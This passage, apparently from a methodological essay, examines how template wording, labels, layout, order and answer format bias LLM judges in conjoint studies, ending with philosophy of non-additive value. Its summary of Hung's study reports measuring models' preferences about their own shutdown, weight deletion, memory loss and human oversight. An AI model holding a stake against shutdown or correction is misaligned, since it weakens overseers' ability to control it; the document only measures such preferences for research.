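Randomising means drawing a style for each description separately, so a programme described plainly may be compared with one described promotionally. This makes individual comparisons less fair, but it also makes style unrelated to the attributes. Over many comparisons, the effects of style therefore average out of the part-worths, which describe the judge's reactions across the whole range of styles. Randomising also adds noise, so the study needs more questions. It suits a conjoint study, where no single profile matters much.

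To rank particular outcomes, it is better to describe each one in the same set of styles and average its scores. The *w*ₛ terms still cancel, and if the *d*ᵢₛ terms are uncorrelated, averaging over four styles cuts their variance to a quarter. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies this reasoning to judges' instructions. It treats three types of prompt as a sample from the many that researchers might have used, and calculates how reliable an average over several prompts would be.

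Averaging across wordings can also hide a difference between them. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time with gain wording and 38% with loss wording. The average of 69% matches neither result, so a researcher should report the two figures separately.

### A template that always says "saved"

In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, both options in each question used the same wording, as a fixed format requires, so neither sounded more attractive because of its presentation. GPT-4.1's majority choice still depended on whether both options mentioned gains or losses. A template with "saved" in every description is therefore fair to all outcomes, but it measures preferences under only one frame.

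A template's wording can affect a judge's answers even when the outcomes involve no risk. Suppose that 12,000 people in the poor district need sight-restoring surgery. A template could state how many regain their sight (1,000 under the smaller programme and 10,000 under the larger) or how many stay blind (11,000 and 2,000). The facts are the same, but the number who regain their sight differs between the programmes by a factor of 10, and the number who stay blind by a factor of 5.5. If a judge responds to the logarithm of whichever number it reads, with equal strength in both cases, the part-worth of the larger programme will be about a quarter smaller when the template states how many stay blind. Every exchange rate that involves the number of people will change too.

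It helps to state both numbers, as in "Of 12,000 people who need surgery, 1,000 regain their sight and 11,000 stay blind," because the judge then doesn't have to infer what happens to the rest. Chandramouli and Gernand note that their two outbreak versions may not read as exact opposites, because the gain version doesn't mention the deaths. Even with both numbers stated, one has to come first, and the description covers the number of people twice but the duration only once.

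The information cards in their experiment offer some evidence on this remedy. The models could choose from seven cards. The benefits card gave what each option would save, and the worst-case card gave what it could lose, so a model that opened both read both kinds of wording. With up to four cards, the gap was much smaller in five models but slightly larger in GPT-4o-mini. However, most of the cards also gave reasons against the risky option, such as delays and side effects, so the gap may have shrunk only because the cards discouraged models from gambling in the loss version.

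*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares statements such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding" in requests for high-stakes advice. Even the study's neutral version mentions the favourable outcome. Chandramouli and Gernand report that switching between gain and loss wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of matched sets, and that putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the effect. This is fairly direct evidence that a fixed format can help, although it concerns how prompts state probabilities rather than how they describe whole outcomes.

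Fixing the format of the answer is a weaker safeguard. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, asked six models to compare two quantities, such as the time two people spent on repairs. When the prompt contained the word "equal", some models wrongly answered "equal" in up to 94% of the cases where the quantities differed. The bias persisted when the models had to answer in a fixed data format.

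### A test that separates wording from facts

A researcher can measure how much a fixed format would help in a particular study. For the aid programme, they would write each of the 16 profiles as the canonical list and in several other styles, such as flat prose, a second flat paraphrase, an advertisement, a clinical report and an emotional news story. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve biases that could suggest further styles, including preferences for a confident tone, references to authorities and needless detail.

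The rewrites must keep the facts the same, which is hard. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of automated peer review, checks both the content and the style of its rewrites before any reviewer sees them. Even so, one of its example rewrites changes a statement that papers in different styles "also differ" in content to the stronger claim that they "invariably differ". To check the aid programme's texts, someone who hasn't seen the profile could read each one and fill in the four attributes. The researcher would then discard any text that led to a wrong answer.

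Six styles give 96 descriptions, which form 4,560 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders takes 9,120 questions. The judge has to compare texts in different styles as well as in the same style, because *w*ₛ cancels when both texts share a style, and the researcher cannot estimate it from those comparisons alone.

Repeating the same questions doesn't show whether differently worded instructions would change a judge's scores. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each the same score both times, which implies a reliability of 1.000. To measure the effect of wording, the paper proposes scoring each response under several versions of the instructions. In a simulation of a judge with no random variation, this design still detected the effect of wording and put reliability at 0.865.

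The same approach works for descriptions. The researcher fits a utility to each of the 96 texts and divides the variance of these utilities among the facts, the general effect of style, and the effect of style that varies by outcome. Suppose these three variances are 1.00, 0.20 and 0.10, and random error is negligible. If each outcome is described in a different style, wording accounts for 0.30 of the total variance of 1.30, or 23%. If every outcome uses the same format, the general effect disappears and wording accounts for 0.10 of 1.10, or 9%. Averaging each outcome's utility over the same five styles would reduce this to about 2%.

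These percentages, like an attribute's share of the variation in utility, depend on the range of outcomes in the study, so an exchange rate is easier to interpret. If an advertisement adds 0.4 to a programme's utility and reaching ten times as many people adds 0.8, the advertisement raises utility as much as reaching 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as many people.

*Content vs. Form* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite student essays, then divides the difference in scores between richer and poorer students into content, style and a remainder. A researcher could use the same method to explain a difference in scores between two programmes whose sponsors had described them in their own words.

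No published study seems to have run the variance test on descriptions of outcomes. The benefit of a fixed format is therefore inferred from experiments on other material, which don't show how much of the wording effect is general enough to cancel.

Much of the wording effect seems to vary from one outcome to another. With information cards, GPT-4.1's gap between gain and loss wording was no more than one point in the scenarios about money, equipment and forest, and nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the type of prompt explained 1.2% of the variance in scores by itself, but its interaction with the choice of judge explained 5.6%. If outcomes and styles interact in a similar way, a fixed format will remove the smaller part of the wording effect and leave the larger part in the scores.

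## How judges react to the template itself

A fixed format gives every outcome the same wording, but the judge can still react to that wording. The label "Consent" appears in every description of the aid programme, so any boost it gives all of them equally cancels out. But the label may also draw more of the judge's attention to the line that follows, which would raise the part-worth of consent. The phrases for the levels are riskier, because each appears in only some descriptions. If the words "staff did not ask recipients" count against an outcome more than the fact they state would, the difference becomes part of the measured weight of consent.

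To measure these reactions, the researcher has to change one part of the template, leave the rest alone, and estimate the part-worths again.

### Labels and the phrases for levels

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added favourable or unfavourable cues to answers that seven judges scored from 1 to 10. Four of the seven kinds of cue, such as a note about what earlier reviewers had thought of the answer, left the answer's text unchanged. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points depending on the judge, with GPT-4.1 affected least and Qwen3 14B most. Favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24 points, and that average leaves out two kinds of favourable cue that lowered scores, one of which was praise from reviewers. When Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, a note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points, and a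 note that most had found it helpful also lowered it, by about 0.46 points.

Unlike an attribute label, a reviewer's opinion is some evidence about an answer, so the judge had a reason to consider it. The results suggest that words with bad associations, such as "violated", need the closest attention, and that researchers can't assume a flattering label will raise a score.

Source labels can also affect a judge's choice between two texts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of summaries that came from the same language model but were labelled as having different origins. The labels moved between 29% and 51% of the probability in the judges' answers toward the summary that the labels favoured.

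A label may have different effects on different texts. According to *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 higher when its label named a rival company's model, while Gemini rated a text about Cournot 0.28 lower. The part of the bias that stayed the same from one text to the next made up 62% of the total for Google's Argon and 57% for OpenAI's Sol, but only 19% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Using the same label everywhere would cancel only that part.

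Labels can even outweigh definitions. Typed decision models are specialised models that return a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of writing text. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tested one such model, Laya, on 683 questions whose options each had a name and a definition. Replacing the names with letters changed 52.4% of its decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, although the definitions remained. On another set of questions, *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that using letters raised a Laya model's accuracy from 74.2% to 89.3%. Laya relied heavily on the original names in both tests, which helped it in the first and misled it in the second. Ordinary chat models may depend less on names, but carefully defining "Consent" at the top of the prompt may still not stop the word itself from influencing the judge.

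The simplest test replaces a label with a synonym and keeps the levels below it the same. "Consent", for example, could become "Agreement" or "Whether staff asked". *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested four wordings of one answer to a question about which of two patients should receive treatment: "decide randomly", "flip a coin", "leave it to chance" and "decline to choose". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose this answer every time under all four wordings, while Llama 3.3 70B was the most sensitive to the change. However, declining to choose is not quite the same as choosing at random, and the test cannot detect any slight reaction to wording in a model that picks the same answer every time.

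A more drastic test replaces the label with an invented word. The prompt could use the label "Veltra" and define it as whether staff asked recipients before starting. If the part-worth of consent then fell from 1.0 to 0.6, the familiar word probably caused much of the difference.

Invented words are not perfectly neutral either. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) studies models' regular preferences among numbers, human names and the names of fictional cities. A prompt can also give a name value. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In half the sessions, the prompt added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and in the other half it included the opposite preference.

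The models then chose between a certain payment and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the certain payment was also 10, the models followed the reported preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the payment if it was in the popular currency and the lottery if it wasn't. They still did so in 17.0% of sessions when the certain payment was only 5, although taking it halved their expected winnings. In a second experiment, the models read only that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, a choice anyone would make if the currencies were equal. The effect was about as large, and GPT-4o always concluded in its written answers that people liked Tenits better.

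This experiment tested reports of what people like, not the sound of the names. It suggests that ordinary labels may be loaded because a model has seen a word like "consent" in many texts whose writers approved of it. It also shows that researchers can use invented labels safely by swapping them between attributes in half the questions, as Yechiam and Tarabeih swapped the currencies, and by keeping any hint of other people's opinions out of the definitions.

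### Technical vocabulary

Scholarly wording seems to have a fairly small effect by itself. When Xu and colleagues had a language model add a few neutral, scholarly terms to answers, Llama 3.1 8B's scores rose by an average of about 0.17 points across nine sets of questions. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised them by about 0.78.

The larger danger is that a technical term adds facts. "Phacoemulsification" is more precise than "sight-restoring surgery", but it also implies that the patients had cataracts and suggests a well-equipped clinic. "Unconditional cash transfer" may lead the judge to draw on published evaluations of such programmes. A change in the part-worth would then reflect a reasonable inference rather than a preference for jargon.

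*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) used hotels with and without Green Key certification and asked each model 20 times, separately from the choices, what the certification was. For the aid programme, a researcher could run the same check by asking the judge what "phacoemulsification" means and what it would expect the clinic, the cost and the risks to be like. If the answers differ from those for "sight-restoring surgery", the two phrases are not interchangeable. If the answers match, the researcher can swap one phrase for the other in the template and check whether the part-worth still changes.

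### Numbers and verbal grades

A template with verbal grades, such as "many people" and "a likely benefit", works only if the judge interprets each grade the same way every time. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people have long attached widely varying probabilities to the same expressions. It also describes an earlier finding that language models interpret these expressions much as people do, but assign the same word a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they already treat as true.

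A judge may read the same probability word differently in different descriptions, which is a problem for a fixed format. If every programme is described as "likely" to succeed, a judge that expects surgery to work better than cash may take "likely" to mean 85% for surgery and 70% for cash. The word's effect then will not cancel out when the judge compares the two programmes.

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) used both numerical and verbal scales in *Can LLMs Make Trade-Offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?*. According to *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026), they described the same intensities first in numbers and then in words, and models responded differently, but they did not report a comparison between the two scales. Hung compared them with an intensity ramp, in which the model has to collect as many points as possible but one option also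 carries a penalty. The score is the level of penalty at which the model stops taking the points.

Numerical and verbal ramps gave similar results, with average scores that correlated at 0.86 across 15 outcomes. This suggests that the two ramps order the outcomes similarly, though about a quarter of the variation in one set of scores is unexplained by the other. The correlation also averages over eight models, so individual models may have disagreed more. The verbal anchors could grade four of the outcomes only by probability, delay, duration or count, not by intensity.

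To test verbal grades in the aid programme, the researcher can first ask the judge how many people "many" means in each kind of programme. If the answer is 5,000 for surgery and 50,000 for cash, the same grade is describing different facts. If the answers are stable, the researcher can replace the words in the template with those numbers and compare the two part-worths.

### The order of attributes and options

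Most experiments on order effects in language models reorder whole options rather than individual attributes. The effects range from trivial to overwhelming, depending on how much else the model has to base its choice on.

*The Default Trap* (2026) gave software agents a list of accounts and reversed its order. In six combinations of model and task, the share of trials in which the agent chose its usual default fell by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. When the prompt stated which account had priority, that statement strongly controlled the choice in either order. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) found small order effects in five of six comparisons between ways of writing instructions. The exception was the pair that models otherwise favored about equally.

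The direction of the order effect also varies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study, people chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six language models chose among three products, and being listed first lowered a product's chances by 16 to 37 points. Even a modest order effect can change a conclusion. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two hotel rooms in every question, the effect of a room's view on GPT-4o's choices became statistically significant.

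If attribute order works in a similar way, it will matter most when two programmes are nearly equal in value, and these comparisons strongly influence exchange rates. The researcher can check for an order effect by randomising the order and fitting the part-worths separately for each position. If the part-worth of consent is 0.8 when it comes last and 1.2 when it comes first, moving its line from the bottom to the top raises its weight by half.

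### Lists, tables and JSON

The layout of a profile can affect whether a model understands it. In *Questionnaire meets LLM*, Nguyen, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) presented survey data in six formats, including HTML, JSON, Markdown and plain text. When models had to look up answers, they were up to 8.8% more accurate with HTML than with Turtle, a format for linked data. Removing the marks that separated parts of the prompt reduced accuracy by 16% to 24%, which is a good reason to show clearly where Option A ends and Option B begins.

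No layout is best for every model. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared Markdown, plain text, prose and tables on five models. The best format for one model at one length was the worst for another. Accuracy differed between formats by as much as 48 percentage points in a text of 128,000 tokens, but recall stayed near its maximum up to at least 64,000 tokens. A description of an aid programme has only five lines, so comprehension is a weak reason to prefer one layout over another. Eliav also cites an earlier comparison by He and colleagues that found no universally best format, and one by Oh and colleagues in which tables did much better than ordinary text.

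All these studies asked questions with correct answers. A layout can also change choices without causing more mistakes. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026), writing the same table differently changed many of every model's decisions, although accuracy hardly changed. For typed decision models, the decisions given a low probability changed most often. When the question is which outcome is better, there is no accuracy figure, and a researcher who uses only one layout cannot tell whether another would give different answers.

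*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) has a good test design. It presents the same two options as plain lines, a bulleted list, a Markdown table, a JSON object (a data format with named fields) and a block of computer code. It varies the tone of the instructions separately, with terse, game-show and storybook versions. For the aid programme, asking about all 120 pairs in both orders under five layouts would take 1,200 questions. The researcher should also run the plain layout twice, since some answers would change even if the layout stayed the same. If 3% of answers change between identical runs and 12% change between the list and the table, the layout probably explains most of the 12%.

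### The form of the answer

Judges respond to the numbers on a rating scale as well as to the outcome. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), moving between scales with 3, 5, 11 and 21 points changed the score by an average of 0.098 on a common scale and put 18.2% of texts into a different category. The effect is worse with unusual ranges. When *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) asked judges to score answers between 0.74 and 1.48, 24.0% of scores differed from the usual ones by more than 10 points after conversion to a common scale. Across the ranges the paper tested, differences this large affected 19.9% of scores in tasks that required judgment and 11.8% in tasks with checkable answers.

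A longer scale does not necessarily give more information. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, calculated that three judges used a scale from 0 to 100 as if it had 7 to 12 levels. A yes-or-no verdict left several candidates tied for the top score in more than three-quarters of cases. In pairwise comparisons, judges favoured a particular position, though not all favoured the same one. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed most with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. Agreement with people is a sensible criterion for choosing a scale to grade essays, but less so for choosing one to learn what a model itself prefers.

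A judge's answers can also depend on whether the template asks what someone did or what they should do. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) gave two models facts about travel options and compared their answers with travellers' choices. When asked what the traveller had chosen, the models matched 54.6% and 51.4% of the choices. When asked what the traveller should choose, with the same description of the options, both matched about 63.9%.

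For the aid programme, the researcher could collect ratings from 0 to 5, ratings from 0 to 100 and forced choices for the same 16 profiles, then compare the exchange rates from each format. If an exchange rate doubles when the judge chooses between profiles instead of rating them, it partly depends on the answer format.

### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

Hung's study measured how much a model's preferences depend on the instrument, which is the complete procedure for eliciting them. It put 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, criticism and loss of memory between conversations, to eight models. Each model answered through five instruments, five times each:

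| Instrument | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Chooses between two described states of the world |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points until a cost, graded in numbers, becomes too high |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with a cost graded in words |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it is about to choose |

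The forced choice used Mazeika and colleagues' wording. This produced 11,400 elicitations to score. The instruments use different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument and then divided their variance among its sources.

The part of a ranking that distinguishes one model from another has two components. One stays the same when the instrument changes, and accounted for 2.7% of the total variance. The other depends on the particular combination of model, instrument and outcome, and accounted for 18.6% of the total variance, or 87.6% of the model-specific variance. In 200 simulated studies in which the instruments had no effect, this second share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. Chance alone would therefore produce some apparent dependence on the instrument, but much less than Hung found.

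The generalisability coefficient is 0.348. This means that if another researcher repeated the study with five new instruments, the differences they found between the models' rankings would be expected to correlate with the original differences at only about 0.35. For a single instrument used once, the coefficient is 0.051.

These figures cover only the differences between models. The models also share preferences, which matter to someone who wants to know how one model ranks the outcomes. If shared preferences are included, Hung's variances imply a coefficient of about 0.65 for the complete study and 0.27 for one instrument used five times. These are much better, but one instrument would still give a poor idea of a model's ranking.

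Results correlated strongly within families of instruments but not across them. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, which is unsurprising because their questions are almost the same, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write the favourable half of the verbal ramp because Keeling and colleagues had used only unfavourable wording. A reversed scale might therefore explain the negative correlation, but not the one near zero. A more basic reason for the mismatch may be that the ramps include an instruction to collect points, so a model's score depends partly on how strictly it follows that instruction.

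The results differed greatly between outcomes. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, so differences between models on that subject were fairly stable across instruments. For deletion of a model's weights, reduced computing power, memory across conversations and leaving a distressing conversation, Hung could not distinguish any stable difference between models from noise. This doesn't mean the models were indifferent to these outcomes.

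Refusals also varied by instrument. The exchange-rate question got usable answers 71.9% of the time and refusals 8.6% of the time, while the verbal ramp got usable answers 92.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were all usable, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers only 63.3% of the time and refused 18.4% of the questions. Every exchange-rate answer from Claude that Hung could score was exactly zero. A study that discards refusals will therefore keep a different selection of answers for each instrument.

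Hung dropped Claude, Llama and Hermes from the main analysis because of the missing answers, leaving five models. Hung kept Gemini, even though 96% of its exchange-rate answers were zero and standardising such scores magnifies the few exceptions. The main result still holds, because it stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one model or instrument.

The study is a single-author preprint from a short research sprint, and nobody has yet replicated it. Its most important limit for choosing a template is that the instruments change the question as well as the description. Hung had planned to vary the wording within each instrument but used only one version of each. The 87.6% therefore doesn't estimate how much a new label or layout would change a model's preferences. The two ramps come closest to a change of template, and their results were largely the same.

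### The same choices in different tasks

The text around a description also matters. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models faced the same choices while working on a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script, or with no task. The prompt stated the task in one line before the options and included a one-line instruction after them to reason within that task before answering.

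One experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as saving lives in different regions, receiving money and nuclear war. The overall ranking was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The changes were largest among animals and human lives. With the school-essay prompt, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions with the video-blog prompt and for none with the other three prompts.

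Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and calculated an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities in each of five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest, and the rates from any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The ratios also become unstable when one outcome has a utility near zero. Always comparing with a gain of $1 million or $100 million avoids much of this problem, but the average range was still about twofold.

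Leaving out the task did not give a neutral result. Among these 50 outcomes, the version without a task was the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit. In a separate experiment on subjective questions about countries, such as which has better "vibes", all five models favoured wealthier countries more without a task than on average across tasks. A bare question therefore acts as another context, perhaps because models treat it as a formal exercise.

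These differences are more than random variation. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of countries in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in temperature. This doesn't prove that the model's values changed, because a model writing for Reddit may be tailoring its answers to the likely tastes of readers there. Trhlik and colleagues leave this possibility open.

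### Using several templates

The best available remedy is to have several people write templates independently and to estimate the part-worths under each one. The writers should receive the same definitions of the attributes and levels but not see one another's drafts. One may choose a labelled list, another a sentence, and another a table with different phrases for the levels. If the exchange rate between people and duration is 5.6, 4.9 and 6.3 under three templates, the researcher can have some confidence in it, but if it ranges from 2 to 40, the average is of little use.

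Independence matters because similar templates share their mistakes. Suppose that each template adds an error with variance τ² to a part-worth, and that the errors of any two templates correlate at ρ. The variance of the average over *k* templates is then

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging over five templates with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a fifth. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the variance falls only to 68% of its original value, and adding more such templates cannot bring it below 60%. Five paraphrases of one template by a language model are likely to have highly correlated errors, since they will probably keep its structure and many of its words. Hung's near-perfect agreement between forced choice and self-prediction is an extreme example of a second measurement that adds almost no information.

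The number of questions rises quickly when a study varies everything at once. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) compared 496 pairs of attributes in two orders under eight configurations with four models, which required 31,744 answers. For the aid programme, asking about 120 pairs ten times in each order takes 2,400 questions per template, so ten templates would take 24,000.

Researchers can avoid most of this increase by repeating each question less often. Hung projects a coefficient of 0.096 for one instrument used five times and 0.210 for five instruments used once each, although both require five answers. Ten instruments used once each do as well as five instruments used five times each, with 10 answers instead of 25. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments used five times each. Templates for the same question probably differ less than Hung's instruments, so fewer should be enough,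 but no published study seems to have estimated how many.

Using each of ten templates once therefore takes no more questions than using one template ten times. The extra work falls mainly on people, who have to write each template and check that it states the same facts in all 16 profiles.

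## Outcomes whose value does not divide into attributes

Several independently written templates can give nearly identical part-worths and still misrepresent what a judge values, because they all list the same attributes and the researcher adds up the part-worths the same way each time. Adding makes sense only if the value of each attribute does not depend on the others. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions for this independence, and some moral philosophers argue that many valuable things do not meet them.

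### When values can be added

The standard treatment is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a textbook by the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The theory has one condition for outcomes that are certain and a stricter one for gambles.

When outcomes are certain, the condition is mutual preferential independence, which *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) defines in terms of trade-offs. The rate at which a judge trades some attributes against each other must not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose a judge values a 30-year benefit for 1,000 people the same as a 5-year benefit for 5,600 when recipients agreed. The judge must then also value the two equally when staff did not ask. With at least three attributes and a few technical assumptions, an additive formula can reproduce the ranking of any judge that meets this condition.

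A researcher can find a serious violation of additivity with two questions, by asking the judge to choose between surgery and cash when both programmes have consent and again when neither does. If the preference reverses, no additive formula can rank the programmes correctly, because consent is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out.

For gambles, the condition is additive independence. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defined it by a person's indifference between special pairs of gambles, and Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, gives a version based on Keeney and Raiffa's book. If *y* and *y*′ are two levels of one attribute, and *z* and *z*′ are two levels of another, the judge must be indifferent between these coin tosses:

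$$\langle (y,z),\ 0.5,\ (y',z')\rangle \ \sim\ \langle (y,z'),\ 0.5,\ (y',z)\rangle$$

Both tosses give a 50% chance of each level, and they differ only in which levels occur together. Utility is additive if and only if the judge is indifferent between the two tosses in every such case.

A judge can meet the condition for outcomes that are certain and fail the one for gambles. Suppose a judge ranks programmes only by person-years, the number of people multiplied by the duration. The logarithm of person-years is the sum of the logarithms of the two attributes, so an additive formula ranks these programmes perfectly. But a coin toss between 10,000 people for 30 years and 1,000 people for 5 years gives 152,500 person-years on average, while one between 10,000 people for 5 years and 1,000 for 30 gives only 40,000. If the judge maximises average person-years, it will strongly prefer the first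 toss. Part-worths that rank riskless outcomes correctly can therefore mislead a researcher who uses them to evaluate risky programmes.

### Surgery that nobody agreed to

The aid programme probably fails even the weaker condition, because operating on people without asking is much worse than giving them money without asking. The second column of the table gives invented utilities for four versions of the programme that reach the same number of people for the same number of years. The other columns show how well two formulas reproduce these utilities.

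| Programme | Utility | Best additive formula | Formula with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, recipients agreed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Surgery, staff did not ask | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cash, recipients agreed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cash, staff did not ask | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With consent, surgery is better than cash by 1, and without consent it is worse by 3. If half of the programmes have consent, the average effect of surgery is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. A researcher who saw only this average would think that the judge rates sight-restoring surgery below cash, although it ranks surgery with consent above every other outcome. The best additive formula gives surgery a part-worth of −1 and consent a part-worth of 2. It gets every outcome's value wrong by 1 and ranks cash with consent first.

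The figure of −1 is still a correct average, but like any average effect, it depends on the mix of profiles. The average becomes positive once more than three-quarters of programmes have consent.

An interaction term corrects the formula. Let *s* be 1 for surgery and 0 for cash, and let *c* be 1 for consent and 0 otherwise. Then

$$V = 1 - 3s + 0c + 4sc$$

The last term applies only when a programme has both surgery and consent. Consent by itself adds nothing, so the two cash programmes are equally good, but it adds 4 to the value of a surgery programme.

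A single interaction is easy to add, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of attributes. Four attributes with two levels each have four part-worths, six interactions between pairs, four among triples and one among all four. The complete formula therefore has 15 terms besides the constant. It fits the 16 profiles perfectly because it effectively gives each profile its own utility, so it can't predict anything about a profile the judge has not seen. With eight attributes, there are 28 pairs and 255 terms in total, and with twelve there are 66 pairs and 4,095 terms.

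Attributes with more levels need even more terms. An additive formula for the presidential candidates in Hainmueller and colleagues' experiment has 32 part-worths, and including an interaction for every pair of attributes adds another 436 terms.

Estimating interactions also takes more data. In a balanced design, estimating the difference between surgery's effects with and without consent takes four times as many ratings as estimating surgery's average effect with the same precision. A language model can answer thousands of questions for little money, so a researcher can usually estimate the interaction between every pair of attributes in a small design.

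For larger designs, Keeney and Raiffa's theory offers a shortcut. Suppose that a judge's preferences among gambles on attribute *Y* do not depend on the level of *Z*, and vice versa. As Panchal shows, the utility is then

$$u(y,z) = k_Y u_Y(y) + k_Z u_Z(z) + k_{YZ}\,u_Y(y)\,u_Z(z)$$

One constant, *k*<sub>YZ</sub>, describes the whole interaction between two attributes, which would otherwise need 25 terms if each attribute had six levels. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* treats the additive formula as a special case of such functions, and discusses using them as approximations when the assumptions are not quite true. But a single constant works only if the better level of one attribute is better at every level of the other. Surgery is better than cash when there is consent and worse when there isn't, so the constant fails in the case where the researcher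 most needs an interaction.

### Organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole organic when its value differs from that sum. His example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness is not worth much by itself either, since being aware of something dull may have no value. But he thought that the awareness of something beautiful is very valuable.

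Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, discusses the example of pleasure at another person's suffering. If pleasure is good and values simply add up, then enjoying another person's suffering makes the situation better. Most people would say the enjoyment makes it worse.

One reply, which Heathwood traces to Kant, is that this pleasure was never good, because happiness is good only in a person with a good will. Moore could not accept this, because he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, and pleasure at suffering might feel exactly like pleasure at someone's good fortune. He therefore insisted that a part keeps the same value in every whole, and that any extra value belongs to the whole.

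The better reply is that "being pleased" has no value, good or bad, because the description is too incomplete. Only a more detailed state, such as being pleased by a particular fact, has a value. Heathwood attributes this view to Michael Zimmerman and suggests that if it works in every case, philosophers can keep the simple idea that values add up.

A conjoint researcher can represent both views. Moore's extra value is the interaction term of 4, and Zimmerman's more detailed states are the levels of a single four-level attribute, running from "surgery that recipients agreed to" to "cash without asking". Both methods give the same four utilities and need the same number of estimates, so we cannot tell from the judge's choices which philosopher is right. Organic unities are therefore a reason to include interactions, but we cannot conclude from them that a template with the right attributes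 must fail.

### Reasons that depend on the context

Holism about reasons, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, is a broader challenge. It holds that a fact that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. Its humour is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. Philosophers call a receptive audience an enabler because it lets the humour count as a reason without being a separate reason to speak. Consent has a similar role in the invented example, since it adds nothing to the value of cash but makes surgery good.

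Particularists conclude that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. Their generalist opponents can reply by making the principles more detailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with promises. Having promised to do something is not always a reason to do it, so the generalist adds that the act must not be immoral, then that nobody extracted the promise under duress, and so on with no obvious stopping point. Dancy answers that the expanded description guarantees that a reason is present somewhere in it, but is not itself the reason. For example, the absence of duress doesn't count in favour of keeping a promise.

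A template designer has the same difficulty. A template might record consent as "Staff asked recipients, who agreed", but that agreement means little if a village leader had threatened anyone who refused, or if nobody had explained the risks. The designer could write "agreed freely after staff explained the risks", but would then have to consider whether the recipients were adults. Dancy's distinction between reasons and enablers matters less here, since a longer consent line that leads to better predictions is useful whether the added details are reasons or enablers.

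Another reply comes from Crisp (2007), who objects in *Ethics without reasons?* that Dancy's examples involve non-ultimate reasons, and suggests that some ultimate reasons never vary. For example, it is hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action.

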